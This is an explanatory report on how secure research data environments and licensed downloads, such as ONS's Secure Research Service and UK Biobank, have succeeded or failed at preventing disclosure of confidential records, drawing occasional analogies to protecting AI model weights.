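# How well secure research data systems have prevented disclosure, and what their record says about protecting AI model weights

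## What secure research data access is and what counts as a failure

Secure research data access lets approved researchers analyse confidential records about people and firms under controls that stop the records from spreading. Statistical agencies, health bodies and universities offer it because the records are useful for research but contain information given in confidence. Desai, Ritchie and Welpton note in *Five Safes* that national surveys normally promise confidentiality explicitly, and that people who file a tax return or see a doctor assume it.

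The researchers work on microdata, meaning data with one record per person, household or firm, rather than totals or averages. Microdata detailed enough for serious research are too revealing to hand out freely, so statistical agencies set up research data centres (RDCs). sdcTools' *Remote access issues* describes the earliest form of RDC as a room inside the agency where researchers could analyse the data but not export them. The UK Office for National Statistics (ONS) ran one called the Virtual Microdata Laboratory. According to the UK Data Service's *Celebrating 21 years of the Secure Research Service (SRS)*, it had standalone computers and a team of four, and researchers had to book sessions and travel to the room.

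Remote connections have since replaced much of the travelling. ONS renamed the laboratory the Secure Research Service in November 2017 and counted 868 active projects there in July 2026. In Britain such a facility is usually called a trusted research environment (TRE), especially if it holds health or administrative records. "Secure environment" is an umbrella term for RDCs and TREs. The United Kingdom has around 100 TREs for health data alone, according to *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* (Jefferson and Smith, 2026). Jefferson and Smith wrote the paper after records from UK Biobank, a health study of 500,000 volunteers, appeared for sale on a Chinese website.

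AI developers face a similar problem when outsiders ask to study model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, much as anyone with a copy of the microdata can search it.

### One project from application to publication

An economist might want to know whether a certain kind of school raises the later earnings of poor pupils. She needs school records linked to earnings records, and she applies to use them in the Secure Research Service. Under the Digital Economy Act 2017, the UK Statistics Authority explains in *Digital Economy Act*, an accredited body must first remove identifying details from the records, then give an accredited researcher access in a secure environment, and then control what she keeps or publishes.

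Her application sets out her aims, methods and the datasets she needs. ONS staff check that it is complete and feasible, the Centre for Applied Data Ethics assesses the ethics, and the department that owns the data has to agree. The UK Statistics Authority then accredits the project on behalf of a Research Accreditation Panel. In the year to September 2026, the median application took 50 working days to approve, including the time researchers spent answering queries, and the median wait for data was another 17 working days.

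Meanwhile she applies for her own accreditation. ONS requires a degree with a substantial share of mathematics or statistics, or three years of quantitative research experience. She takes a course on data security and how results can identify people, passes an assessment, and agrees to a declaration committing her to protect confidentiality. Full accreditation lasts five years, and her name normally goes on a public register.

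Where she may log in depends on the most restrictive dataset in her project. ONS allows access to some data only from a safe room at one of two ONS offices or from a SafePod, a self-contained secure room usually at a university. She may use other data from her employer's office, and some from home, if her employer has the right agreement with ONS and she works from the address on her registration form. She may not connect from abroad, and she may use her phone only to receive login codes. ONS monitors the sessions continuously.

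Once inside, she works almost as if the data were on her own machine, though they stay on the remote server. She can run regressions, draw charts and use machine learning, as long as the machine learning produces only tables, charts, written reports or code. ONS does not let anyone bring a machine learning model file into the service or take one out.

After some weeks she has a table that she wants to show a co-author, so she files a request to release it. Anything that leaves the system this way is called an "output". ONS officers check that each output fits the project's aims and protects the people in the data, according to ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance* (2024). This review is called output checking, and the technical barrier that holds files until someone has checked them is called an airlock. For school records, the Department for Education's *Statistical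 Disclosure Control Policy for DfE data* (2026) sets a default minimum of 10 people behind any count, though researchers can argue for an exception. The UK Data Service, which runs a comparable British facility called the Secure Lab, responds within about five working days by releasing the output, rejecting it with reasons, or asking a question.

Once ONS clears the table for release, the economist may keep it indefinitely, share it within the agreed scope of the project and publish it. She sends the finished paper to ONS, exports her code and asks for the project to close. The microdata have stayed in the secure system throughout.

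### The Five Safes

Nearly every secure environment in Britain, and many elsewhere, describes these steps with a framework called the Five Safes. It names five controls:

- Safe projects: the use of the data is lawful, ethical and of public benefit.
- Safe people: the data holder can trust the researchers to use the data properly.
- Safe settings: the place and the technology limit unauthorised use.
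- Safe data: the records themselves carry a limited risk of identifying anyone.
- Safe outputs: the published results reveal nothing about individuals.

ONS developed the framework in 2003 to explain the Virtual Microdata Laboratory to its board. The original version had four parts because it dealt with identified data. The fifth, "safe data", was added in 2007, and the name Five Safes came in 2013. Ritchie's *The 'Five Safes'* groups projects, people and settings as managerial controls, and data and outputs as statistical controls.

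The word "safe" can mislead because, as Desai and colleagues stress, safety here is "a measure, not a state". A data holder can accept very revealing records if the other controls are strong, but has to make the records less revealing if those controls are loose. One control can therefore fail while the rest hold. If the economist logs in from a hotel instead of her registered address, the safe setting has failed, but that does not mean anyone has seen data they should not have.

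The framework also doesn't specify how much safety is enough. Desai and colleagues concede that nobody can calculate the chance that someone will try to defeat the protections, and that data holders can rely only on history and psychology. Judgments about safety therefore depend heavily on the record of past failures, and on which failures people choose to record.

### Lending libraries and reference libraries

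Secure environments are at one end of a range of ways to share data, and open data, which anyone may download, is at the other. The publisher of an open file cannot control who uses it or why, so all the protection has to be in the data itself, as the Five Safes website points out. The Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026) warns that microdata safe enough for public release may be of little use for research, and gives a census file for teaching as an example.

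Licensed download lies in between. The researcher receives a copy with some detail removed and promises by contract to protect it, not to identify anyone and, often, to delete it at the end. These promises can be awkward to keep. Desai and colleagues recall a project whose licence required the destruction of every copy, including backups, so the researchers had to load the data onto their server each morning and remove them each evening before the overnight backup ran.

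Agencies commonly offer several ways to access the same data source. British researchers can get the Quarterly Labour Force Survey as public tables, as a licensed file, or in full detail inside a secure environment.

Green and Ritchie, in *The UK Biobank breach shows the need for data management training*, compare a secure research system to a reference library, where readers consult books on the premises, and contrast it with a lending library, which lets books leave and depends on the borrower. The comparison may understate the risk of lending data, because a researcher who returns a dataset may have kept copies. The operator of a secure environment can monitor what goes in and out, whereas a data holder that has sent licensed copies to a thousand institutions has to rely on each of them to do so. Some bodies have used both models. UK Biobank sent researchers copies from 2012 onwards, and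 by 2024 it had moved most new access to its own platform, with exceptions.

### What de-identification removes

Both kinds of system usually supply de-identified data. ADR UK, a programme that opens government records to researchers, describes de-identification as the removal of names, contact details and identifying numbers. In pseudonymisation, a related method, the data holder replaces the name or number with a code and keeps the key somewhere else. Researchers can then follow one person through several years of records without knowing who it is, but anyone who obtains the key can turn the codes back into names or numbers. Ritchie observes that under the European Union's 2016 data protection regulation, pseudonymisation is one possible safeguard, and whether people are identifiable also depends on the practical controls on the data.

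Neither technique makes a record anonymous. Postcode, age, sex and occupation remain, and together they may fit only one person. Some values can identify a person on their own. Desai and colleagues give the example of a 109-year-old man living in Brussels. Rocher and Morley point out in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* that individual records are often unique in datasets with common demographic and health attributes. They add that this is why UK law does not use de-identification as its test. Under the regulator's guidance, data are personal if someone could re-identify them using public resources and ordinary investigative techniques.

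### Five kinds of failure

People who run these systems use the word "breach" for at least five different things.

A rule violation is a breach of the conditions of access, whether or not any data got out. ONS can suspend a researcher for connecting by the wrong route. The Administrative Data Research Network (ADRN), a British partnership of universities, government departments and statistical authorities, could also penalise a breach of procedure when information security had held, under its *Breaches policy and procedures* (2015). Failing to report the impact of one's research might bring only an official warning. An uncontained data breach brought a suspension of at least six months, while false information on an application form brought permanent suspension. The severity of a penalty is therefore a poor guide to how much data escaped.

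Extraction means removing microdata from a secure environment without permission, whatever the motive and whatever happens to the file afterwards. However, ADRN punished "contained" breaches more lightly than "uncontained" ones.

Statistical disclosure means learning something about an identifiable person or firm from published results. It can happen even when everyone has obeyed the rules. The Government Analysis Function describes how subtracting one harmless table from another can reveal information about someone. In an invented example, one table reports that a nursery has 40 children aged 0 to 4, of whom 12 have a social worker. Another reports 41 children aged 0 to 5, of whom 13 have a social worker. Every count is above ten. But 41 minus 40 leaves one five-year-old, whom every parent at the nursery can identify, and 13 minus 12 shows that this child has a social worker.

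Re-identification means linking a de-identified record to the person it describes. A journalist looking for a story might do this deliberately, or a friend might do it by accident after recognising unusual details of the person's life, which statisticians call spontaneous recognition. Re-identification can happen without any file leaving a secure environment, for example if a researcher reading hospital records recognises a former neighbour.

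The last kind is harm to a person, such as distress, lost money or a lost job. ADRN's committee weighed the likely impact on the people in the data separately from the data's sensitivity, and its policy noted that the level of distress is a consideration under the Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007. Harm does not depend on a correct identification. A man can suffer when a newspaper wrongly matches him to a psychiatric record, and volunteers may be distressed to learn that strangers hold their records even if nobody can tell whose they are. But an academic who re-identifies a record to prove a point, and tells only the data holder, may harm no one.

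### Counting one invented case

Suppose an approved researcher gives her password to a colleague outside the project. The platform's rules forbid downloads, but its software does not block them, and the colleague copies a file of 5,000 patient records to a laptop. Nobody identifies the patients, the file never leaves the laptop, and no patient comes to harm.

| What the data holder counts | Failures | Reason |
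|---|---|---|
| Statistical disclosure, re-identification or harm | 0 | Nobody learned anything about an identifiable patient, and no patient suffered |
| Extraction | 1 | One file left the platform |
| Rule violation | 2 | The researcher shared a password, and the colleague copied the file |

Even the last row is open to argument. ADRN's policy defined a security incident as one or more unwanted events, so a manager could truthfully report the password and the copying as a single incident. A regulator interested in exposure might just as truthfully count 5,000, one for each patient.

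Real claims of a clean record are just as loosely worded. In March 2026 Rory Collins, the chief executive of UK Biobank, told participants that after 14 years there was no evidence of any of them being "unwillingly identified", and that there had been no hack or data breach of UK Biobank. He acknowledged in the same letter that some researchers had unintentionally put de-identified participant data on public websites. Both statements can be true. "Unwillingly identified" covers only re-identification, and it excludes a volunteer whom the *Guardian* matched to her record with her help. "Data breach" seems to mean an intrusion into UK Biobank's own systems. Rocher and Morley accuse UK Biobank of playing down the exposure of files in public view, which neither term covers. By June, the chair of UK Biobank's Oversight Committee was using "breach" to mean a rule violation, calling the Chinese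 sale offer a "serious breach" of the agreement with the research institutions (UK Biobank, 2026).

Counting prosecutions also makes the record look better than it is. Desai and colleagues know of no national statistical institute that has pursued a criminal case against a researcher for misusing data, but they report that breaches do occur. Most are mistakes, and the next largest group are deliberate short cuts by researchers who found a rule inconvenient.

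The claim that "no microdata have left without permission" is informative about a secure environment, where only checked results should leave, but almost uninformative about licensed download, where every user already has a permitted copy. For licensed download, the useful claim would be that no copy has reached anyone outside the licence and that users deleted their copies when they promised to, but the data holder can seldom know either.

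## Rule-breaking by approved researchers in secure environments

A secure environment keeps microdata on the operator's computers, but an approved researcher can still break its rules by lending a login to a colleague, photographing the screen, or running an unapproved analysis. Operators publish detailed rules against all of this. The few available counts cover different kinds of system and failure, so it is hard to establish how often researchers break the rules.

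### New Zealand's list of breaches

In March 2018 Thomas Beagle, chair of the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties, asked the country's statistical agency, Stats NZ, for a full list of violations involving the Integrated Data Infrastructure (IDI). Stats NZ (2021) describes the IDI as a large research database about people and households. It links records on education, income, benefits, migration, justice and health. Researchers use it in the Data Lab, a secure virtual desktop.

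In *Breaches of IDI policy*, Beagle (2018) asked Stats NZ for every instance since the IDI began in which an individual had breached a policy on access to it. Beagle also asked for the date of each breach, the policy breached, the person's employer, how long the breach went undiscovered, what Stats NZ did about it and, if known, its purpose. Stats NZ replied with a letter and a table of policy breaches.

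Those details matter because a bare total would mix trivial breaches with serious ones. The University of Waikato's *UoW site security and access policy* describes some of the everyday rules for the university's own IDI room. The door beeps constantly if left open for more than 45 seconds, and swipe cards open it for approved researchers, certain IT staff and managers, and one specified cleaner. A researcher who lets an unapproved colleague follow her in has broken the access rules, even if the colleague never sees a record. A researcher who looks up a neighbour's benefit history has also broken them, and a bare total would count the two breaches equally.

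Stats NZ's reply also referred to a yearly audit of the data labs. When another requester asked for the audits in July 2018, Stats NZ needed more time because it had to tell each of its 33 labs about the release (Ryan 2018, *IDI Security policies and audits*). A yearly audit is suited to finding lasting faults, such as a screen that people can read from the corridor, but it is much less likely to catch someone who copied a few figures into a notebook one afternoon.

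### Counts from other systems

The largest number comes from the Luxembourg Income Study, which holds household surveys from many countries and restricts researchers much more than the Data Lab does. Researchers send program code to its remote job server, LISSY, and receive the results, but they never see the microdata. *Confidentiality and linked data* (Ritchie and Smith, 2018) reports no confidentiality breach in more than 10,000 LISSY requests.

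That is reassuring about job servers, but it is weak evidence about remote desktops like the one at ONS. Job server users never see the records, so they cannot photograph them or recognise a neighbour in them. The figure also counts only confidentiality breaches, so it would not include a researcher who shared a LISSY password without revealing anyone's data. The 10,000 requests came from a smaller number of people, many of whom presumably sent the same program several times with small changes.

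Australia had a worse experience with a similar system, the Australian Bureau of Statistics' Remote Access Data Laboratory (RADL). Ritchie and Smith describe users deliberately breaking the rules in co-ordinated attacks on the system. The users wanted to gain control rather than to identify people.

dbGaP, an American archive of genetic data that researchers download under licence, offers a rough comparison. *Routes for breaching and protecting genetic privacy* (2013) cites a review that found 8 data management incidents in close to 750 studies, or about 1%. Most involved technical rules, and there were no reports of a breach of participants' privacy. But the review relied on periodic reports from users, so it could include only incidents they noticed and chose to disclose. The 1% figure therefore can't be used as a rate for secure environments, where the operator can watch at least some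 of what happens.

As recently as 2023, Britain lacked the basic data needed to calculate a rate of rule-breaking. Green and Ritchie (2023), in *Using pedagogical and psychological insights to train analysts using confidential data*, write that no organisation providing data services formally collected data on whether trained users complied with the aims of their training, partly because non-compliance was hard to define. An operator that logs the incidents it hears about may still not know what share of its users follow the rules.

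### How researchers break the rules

The simplest way to take data out of a secure environment is to copy it from the screen, which requires no technical skill. Statistics Denmark's *Sanction rules* list taking a screenshot and transcribing from the screen as examples of violations. A remote system can block downloads, but it cannot stop a researcher from writing down what she reads.

ONS accepted early on that a researcher using its Virtual Microdata Laboratory could identify a company and remember something about it. The laboratory made it practically impossible to remove data electronically, according to Ritchie (2005) in *Access to business microdata in the UK*, but Ritchie called the risk from memory irreducible. Banning pens and paper would not remove it, and ONS could not anonymise company records without destroying almost all the information in them.

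A researcher can carry only a small amount of information out in memory, but that may be enough to expose one person. *Not fit for Purpose* (2020), a critique of the Five Safes, points to examples in which someone could target an individual using only what an analyst could remember and the tools normally available in a secure environment. An analyst could not realistically remove a whole dataset this way, but could learn one politician's diagnosis.

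Supervision helps if the supervisor is in the room and understands what they are seeing. Ritchie writes that in 2005 the US Census Bureau stationed its own employees at each research data centre, while Statistics Denmark let approved researchers connect from their desks. The weak point of the Danish arrangement was the difficulty of ensuring that only approved users used the terminal. ONS tried an intermediate approach at its Southport office, where local managers watched for anyone writing down confidential data. The managers did not know the datasets and might not recognise a leak, so ONS authorised them to "remove first, question later".

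When researchers work from home, ONS can monitor the remote session but can't see what they write on paper. Magder, Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge in *In defence of Scientific Use Files* (2025) that a researcher could complete the training, agree to the terms, then write down results from the screen and publish them without staff noticing.

Other violations start during ordinary programming. A researcher whose code keeps failing may inspect individual rows to find the fault and realise whose record she is reading. Statistics Denmark cites identifying someone while troubleshooting as an example of a thoughtless breach. In cases where users have transferred files containing microdata, it considers whether they ignored a warning from the transfer tool.

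Some well-intentioned researchers knowingly bypass a security measure to make their work easier, for example by copying a dataset to a personal device. *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud* (2019) calls this a "workaround breach" and treats it as a separate threat from accidents and deliberate attacks. It needs separate treatment because a warning about criminals won't deter researchers who see themselves as careful scientists with a deadline to meet.

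Suppose a doctoral student has to submit a chapter on Friday. She finishes her regression on Wednesday, but the output checkers usually take five working days. She copies six coefficients from the screen into her draft and files the release request afterwards. The checkers approve the coefficients the following week. She has exposed nobody, but she has broken the rules and learned that she can do so without consequences.

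Long approval times create similar pressure earlier in a project. *ReLEAF* (2026), which proposes a quicker form of access, cites waits of 8 to 15 months at three UK health-data providers. It also says researchers can find it hard to specify a purpose and an analysis plan before they have seen the data. A researcher who thinks of a better question after approval can apply to change the project or run the new analysis without asking. Magder and colleagues think a data service would be unlikely to notice a researcher using a dataset for a slightly different purpose, whether in a TRE or on a downloaded copy.

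*Design choices* says that researchers never follow institutional policies perfectly, and that an institution is morally responsible when they avoid its secure facilities despite a rule requiring their use. It therefore recommends making the secure system pleasant enough that people choose to use it. That should reduce the temptation to work elsewhere, but it won't remove delays from legal review or output checking.

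### How rare is malice?

Felix Ritchie, who wrote the 2005 ONS paper, and several co-authors have argued that data holders worry too much about malicious researchers and too little about ordinary human behaviour. Green and Ritchie call the risk of malicious misuse by genuine researchers "vanishingly small", but the risk of accidental misuse, or of deliberate misuse to avoid onerous restrictions, "non-negligible".

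They give no figure or source for either half of the claim. The claim fits Desai and colleagues' ranking, which put mistakes first and short cuts second. But that ranking also came without numbers, and Ritchie co-wrote both papers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Magder and colleagues are more open about the problem. They believe that researchers are well-intentioned but sometimes "careless and self-centred", and they concede that their evidence is largely anecdotal or informal. They were writing mainly about downloaded files, and found almost no evidence on how researchers behave with them. But their belief is about researchers in general, so the admission matters for secure environments too.

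Malice is probably uncommon, because approved researchers have given their names, qualifications and employers, and many depend on continued access for their careers. They also usually want a statistical result, and a single person's record is of little use for that.

However, the known cases probably make malice look rarer than it is. A careless researcher may report herself, as Danish rules require, but someone who took a record to sell it or to embarrass a former spouse has good reason to keep quiet, and may need only a pencil to copy it. *ReLEAF* points out more generally that checks before access cannot fully prevent or detect misuse afterwards.

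The claim also depends on what "genuine" means. If someone joins a project to steal data, one can preserve the claim by saying afterwards that the person was never a genuine researcher, but the operator has to decide whom to admit beforehand. Similarly, whether the users in the Australian attacks count as malicious depends on the definition, because they acted deliberately and together but were not trying to identify anyone.

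Vetting would also partly explain a low rate of malice. *Not fit for Purpose* observes that secure environments usually admit only people who already count as highly safe, and that a remote environment depends on its users not actively trying to get around the protections. An operator that relaxed its admission rules could not assume the rate would stay the same.

The claim about accidents and short cuts has better support. Statistics Denmark has written penalties for thoughtless breaches, and the designers of one secure system thought workarounds common enough to plan for, but neither gives a rate. "Vanishingly small" is the judgment of people with long experience of these systems, and it may well be right, but nobody has measured it.

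### Penalties for people and institutions

A penalty deters researchers only if they believe the operator would use it. Before 2002, ONS took on outside researchers under nominal £1 contracts, which were common in many countries. If a researcher broke the terms, Ritchie explains, ONS could ask for its £1 back, which was trivial, or seek a criminal prosecution, which was too drastic for most cases.

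ONS replaced these with contracts that tied researchers to their institutions. If a researcher breached confidentiality, ONS would approach the university or department, which would handle discipline in all but the most serious cases. ONS also talked to academic funders about linking grants to an institution's trustworthiness. Some researchers resented the suggestion that they might not be trustworthy.

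Statistics Denmark goes further and can suspend an entire institution. It calls a breach "less severe" if it was thoughtless or accidental and "severe" if it was conscious, such as an attempt to identify people. It also considers how much microdata the user transferred and whether the user reported the breach. The suspensions for its researcher scheme become longer as breaches accumulate within two years:

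| Breach within two years | Less severe | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| First | Until Statistics Denmark can approve a report | 3 months |
| Second | 1 month | 3 months, with possible termination of the institution's or user's agreement |
| Third | 3 months | 6 months |
| Fourth | Individual assessment, with possible termination of the institution's agreement | Individual assessment, with possible termination of the institution's agreement |

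Statistics Denmark's lighter sanctions close the user's access and the project, while the heavier ones close access for every user and project at the institution. Statistics Denmark disregards breaches more than two years old. It does not punish an isolated failure to follow the rules on statistical disclosure, but repeated failures can lead to sanctions against the institution. The rules set out the penalties but not how often Statistics Denmark has imposed them.

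Statistics Denmark counts breaches by institution, which can produce odd results. Suppose a student takes a screenshot of an error message, notices that it includes several people's records, deletes it and reports herself. Statistics Denmark suspends her and closes the project to everyone on it. Her university must then submit a report and a plan showing what it has done to prevent a repeat, and statements of good intent are not enough. Once Statistics Denmark considers the report adequate, it takes about eight working days to reach a decision. If a colleague under the same authorisation accidentally transfers microdata the following year, that counts as the institution's second breach, so the penalty is a month's suspension even though the colleague has never broken a rule before.

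This gives institutions a strong reason to train and supervise their staff, but it also discourages the student from reporting the screenshot, because a report stops her co-authors' work and makes the next person's penalty worse. Statistics Denmark tries to offset this by treating a prompt report as a mitigating circumstance. Whether that is enough depends on how likely she thinks she is to get caught, and she may think it unlikely for a screenshot on her own computer.

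Institutional penalties can also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. *Restricted data management* says that negotiating data agreements can be a tremendous burden for small institutions. It adds that requiring an institution's involvement may shut out researchers without much leverage. It suggests template agreements, and exemptions for people with a good record as users elsewhere.

The harshest recent penalty fell on three Chinese institutions, which permanently lost access to UK Biobank data in 2026 after it was offered for sale, according to Wonkhe's *data security is a question of trust*.

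There is little evidence that penalties change behaviour. *Restricted data management* reports that data users care more about losing access, funding and reputation than about legal penalties. Many users of downloaded files have told Magder and colleagues that they are committed to the conditions of access when they understand that the data might otherwise be withdrawn. Both points suggest that suspension deters researchers more than prosecution does. But they concern what researchers say they fear, and people who intend to break a rule are unlikely to tell the data service. A better test would compare violations before and after an operator changed its penalties, using the same detection methods throughout.

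### Whether training changes behaviour

Older training courses relied on fear. In what Green and Ritchie call the "policing" model, the trainer treats researchers as potential intruders and tells them about prison, fines and loss of access. In 2017 ONS commissioned a new course, Safe Researcher Training. Green, Ritchie and Tilbrook report in *Teaching researchers about data protection law* that the course is now compulsory for users of secure environments run by ONS, the UK Data Archive, HM Revenue and Customs and several other bodies. They consider teaching researchers the law "a terrible idea".

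The new course tries to make researchers feel that they share responsibility for the data. In one exercise, they receive cards with photographs of film characters and short descriptions, such as a friendly person who talks too much and will break rules for a good cause. They then choose whom they would want on a team handling confidential data. The exercise is meant to show how liking or admiring a colleague can lead someone to overlook a violation. Two cards are labelled only "Professor" and "PhD student". Civil servants tend to trust the professor, while academics, when pressed, are much more likely to trust the student.

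About 5% of trainees fail the final test, and the rate has barely changed since the course began. Scores do not differ significantly between the organisations that teach it. Green and Ritchie take this as a sign that the material is robust, but it could also mean that the test does not measure what the course is meant to teach. Some trainers replaced the film characters with stick figures, which made the exercise on bias pointless, and others went back to telling trainees the right answers. If scores stayed the same despite these changes, they are probably a poor measure of attitudes. Green and Ritchie note that people learn while taking the test, and that a good score does not necessarily predict later conduct.

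Their most direct evidence comes from a project team of about fifteen people they had trained in the same way. A formal review three years later found that the team remembered almost none of the specifics but had absorbed the attitudes and were promoting them. That is encouraging, but the group was small, and a change in attitudes does not show that violations fell.

Some of the supporting psychological evidence is weak. Green and Ritchie claim that academics are motivated mainly by personal interest, and cite a 2015 paper by Kim and Kim that, judging by its title, is about elderly Koreans learning English. The claim may still be true of economists who work with tax records.

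Training has a clearer effect on the quality of what researchers ask to release. Ritchie reported in 2005 that ONS's compulsory course made a significant difference to how long outputs took to clear. Some had objected that teaching researchers how disclosure control works would also teach them how to evade it. ONS replied that no practical check would stop a researcher determined to smuggle results out, and that trained researchers helped to find problems. Several of the course's examples came from researchers' questions.

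## Leaks of data that researchers were allowed to download

Licensed download is the obvious comparison for secure environments. Researchers in the two systems have similar jobs and deadlines, and many have used UK Biobank's records under both. Under a licence, however, each research group holds its own copy of the data, so one careless upload can put the microdata themselves on the internet.

### How a copy escapes

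Suppose an epidemiologist has downloaded 50,000 health records to a university server and keeps them in the same folder as her code. A journal accepts her paper and asks her to publish the code so that others can check it. She uploads the whole folder to GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, forgetting that it contains the records. Anyone can now download them. If she deletes the records a month later, they will remain in the project's version history unless she removes them there too, and strangers may already have copies.

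A researcher could also leak data without uploading a data file. Many researchers work in notebooks, documents that store code together with its results. If a researcher displays the first few rows of a table to check them, the notebook can save those rows. In April 2026 Luc Rocher, the privacy researcher who wrote with Morley about UK Biobank, used the name Cynddl to open a forum discussion titled *UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub*. One commenter blamed notebooks for the leaks. Another, who claimed to have worked in the field, wrote that hardly anyone seemed to understand how or why to keep data out of a repository, a shared project folder. Both comments are anonymous anecdotes, but the mistake they describe is an ordinary one.

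UK Biobank has known since 2022 that participants' data could end up online inside analysis code or through something the code referred to. It warned researchers about this that October in *Use of 3rd party code-sharing repositories (e.g. GitHub)* (2022). Collins (2026) told participants in *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* that the researcher in the first case removed the data immediately. UK Biobank then found more cases as journals encouraged more researchers to share their code.

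UK Biobank supports code sharing, and some journals require it. Since 30 April 2026, its *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* has required researchers to run new files through a checking tool before posting code on GitHub. They must also register their accounts on GitHub and similar sites. The requirement came three and a half years after the first warning. The policy should catch some future mistakes, but it does not remove data from old repositories, and someone who obtained a copy second-hand is unlikely to register an account.

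### What researchers left on GitHub

The *Guardian*'s investigation, published on 14 March 2026, found that de-identified health data had appeared online dozens of times, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (2026). One dataset contained millions of hospital diagnoses and their dates for more than 400,000 people, about four-fifths of UK Biobank's volunteers.

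UK Biobank has used the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law that lets copyright owners send websites notices demanding the removal of material, to get such files taken down. Rocher and Morley, citing the *Guardian*, put the number of notices at 80 or more. By 23 April, Rocher's tracker listed 110 notices, which named 197 repositories belonging to 170 developers. About a quarter of the files were genetic. Another large share were tables, which Rocher thought could include health records.

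The tracker probably misses many leaks. Rocher believes that UK Biobank sends copyright notices only as a last resort, when it cannot identify the GitHub user. medConfidential, which campaigns for the privacy of medical records, says in *The latest (March 2026) Biobank mess (and consequences for everyone else)* (2026) that UK Biobank admits every notice follows a failed attempt to identify and contact the researcher. If so, the tracker omits researchers who deleted their files after an email from UK Biobank. It also omits files that UK Biobank has not found. On the other hand, the 197 repositories may result from fewer than 197 separate mistakes, because programmers often copy each other's repositories.

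Rocher also suspects that UK Biobank never approved most of the users who received these notices. That would be more serious than a careless upload by an approved researcher, because the data would already have reached someone outside the licence, who then published them. But this is an inference, since an approved researcher with an obscure username who ignored UK Biobank's emails would look the same to an outsider.

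Removing a file from GitHub does not remove copies held elsewhere. Collins assured participants in March that UK Biobank had already got data removed from a code archive mentioned by the *Guardian*. In April Rocher knew of about 30 repositories that UK Biobank had asked GitHub to delete but that people could still find on another site, from which UK Biobank had previously got data removed. Leaked model weights are likewise impossible to recall once others have copied them.

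Collins attributed the leaks to "a small proportion" of researchers, which is fair. Even if all 170 developers were approved researchers, they would be less than 1% of the more than 20,000 people UK Biobank has approved. But the number of careless researchers is a poor guide to how many people they exposed, since one file covered most of the study's volunteers.

### The test on a consenting volunteer

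The *Guardian* also tested whether it could find a person in the data. A volunteer gave a reporter her month and year of birth and details of a major operation. The reporter used them to find her hospital diagnoses.

Rough arithmetic shows why so little information can be enough to identify a volunteer. Suppose the 400,000 people in a file were born at an even rate over 30 years. About 1,100 of them would share any one month and year of birth. If one in 100 had undergone the same operation, 11 would remain. If those operations were spread evenly over 20 years, also knowing the year of the operation would leave only the volunteer more often than not.

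Besides names, UK Biobank withholds exact dates of birth, the hospitals that admitted people, rare occupations and unedited notes, according to its *Oversight Committee Report* (2026). But medical researchers need diagnoses and often their dates, and the exposed file contained both.

Collins replied that the test was not a failure of confidentiality because the volunteer had supplied the information herself. He argued that nobody could identify a participant without specific matching information from another source. In June the Oversight Committee reported no known cases of participants being identified against their will, which it expressed as a rate of less than 1 in 500,000 over 14 years.

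Rocher and Morley answered that the *Guardian* had needed only two easily known facts. medConfidential similarly argued that volunteers have met many people who know something about their health, and that one known event can lead to the rest of a person's record. The disagreement is about whether the reporter represents an acquaintance or a stranger. A colleague who signed the volunteer's birthday card and visited her in hospital might know both facts without her help, but a stranger would have a much harder time learning them. The test shows that an acquaintance could find a volunteer's record, but a single success does not show how often such attempts would work.

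The rate of 1 in 500,000 is much less informative than it looks, because it includes only cases known to UK Biobank, which cannot monitor searches of leaked files on other people's computers. The Oversight Committee conceded that the evidence on re-identification lacked "probabilistic rigour" and recommended an external study of the risk that accounts for new AI models.

Rocher and Morley also worried that people would lose trust even if no one was identified. They cite Care.data, a planned central database of family doctors' records in England, which collapsed in 2016 after 1.5 million people opted out of wider uses of their data. Far fewer people have withdrawn from UK Biobank. Earlier press reports about insurers using its data led to 31 confirmed withdrawals, and reports about Chinese researchers using it led to 166. However, people who volunteered for a study are probably more committed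 to research than patients whose records would have entered a database by default.

### Copies that nobody can account for

Files on GitHub are at least visible. Far more copies are on university servers and researchers' computers, where UK Biobank cannot see them. Its agreements normally lasted up to three years and required institutions to delete the data at the end. The Oversight Committee's report gives these approximate numbers:

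| What UK Biobank counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Projects that received downloads between 2012 and mid-2024 | More than 4,000 |
| Ongoing projects with downloaded data in mid-2024 | 3,000 |
| Projects with downloaded data that had not finished by April 2026 | 1,200 |
| Institutions allowed to download before August 2024 | 1,500 |
| Institutions with expired agreements that had not confirmed deletion | 700 |
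| Institutions with exemptions from the 2024 restriction on downloads | 200 |

Subtracting the unfinished projects from the total suggests that at least about 2,800 projects should already have deleted their data. The number of institutions involved is harder to work out, because one project can include several institutions, each with its own agreement.

The 700 institutions have not necessarily kept any data. A university may have wiped the server years ago and ignored the reminder, or the only person who knew where the files were may have left. A confirmation also doesn't prove that every copy was deleted, because a professor can honestly confirm that the project folder is gone while a former student still has a copy on a laptop. UK Biobank's agreements allow it to audit deletion, and the Oversight Committee told it to start doing so, beginning where the risk is greatest.

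UK Biobank had relied heavily on institutions to assess themselves. Each had to declare once a year that it was complying with its agreement. The Oversight Committee's report calls these declarations a "real-time mechanism" for oversight, which overstates how often they were made. UK Biobank also compared publications with the approved projects and checked the authors' names, but a published paper cannot show whether its authors deleted the data.

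Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, sees the same weakness in any system that relies mainly on review before access. Inoue is mainly concerned with the movement of data after approval, rather than with data sharing or international collaboration as such, and therefore wants oversight to continue for as long as researchers use the data. Such oversight is much easier when the data holder runs the computer that researchers work on.

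Approved researchers can also pass copies on privately. Rocher and Morley mention a group promoting racist pseudoscience whose members were filmed in 2024 claiming to have obtained UK Biobank data. Digital Health reported that UK Biobank has rejected claims that researchers from a "race science" network accessed its volunteers' health information. Neither side can easily prove its claim when thousands of projects have held copies, because a data holder can check whom it approved but not everyone to whom those people gave a file.

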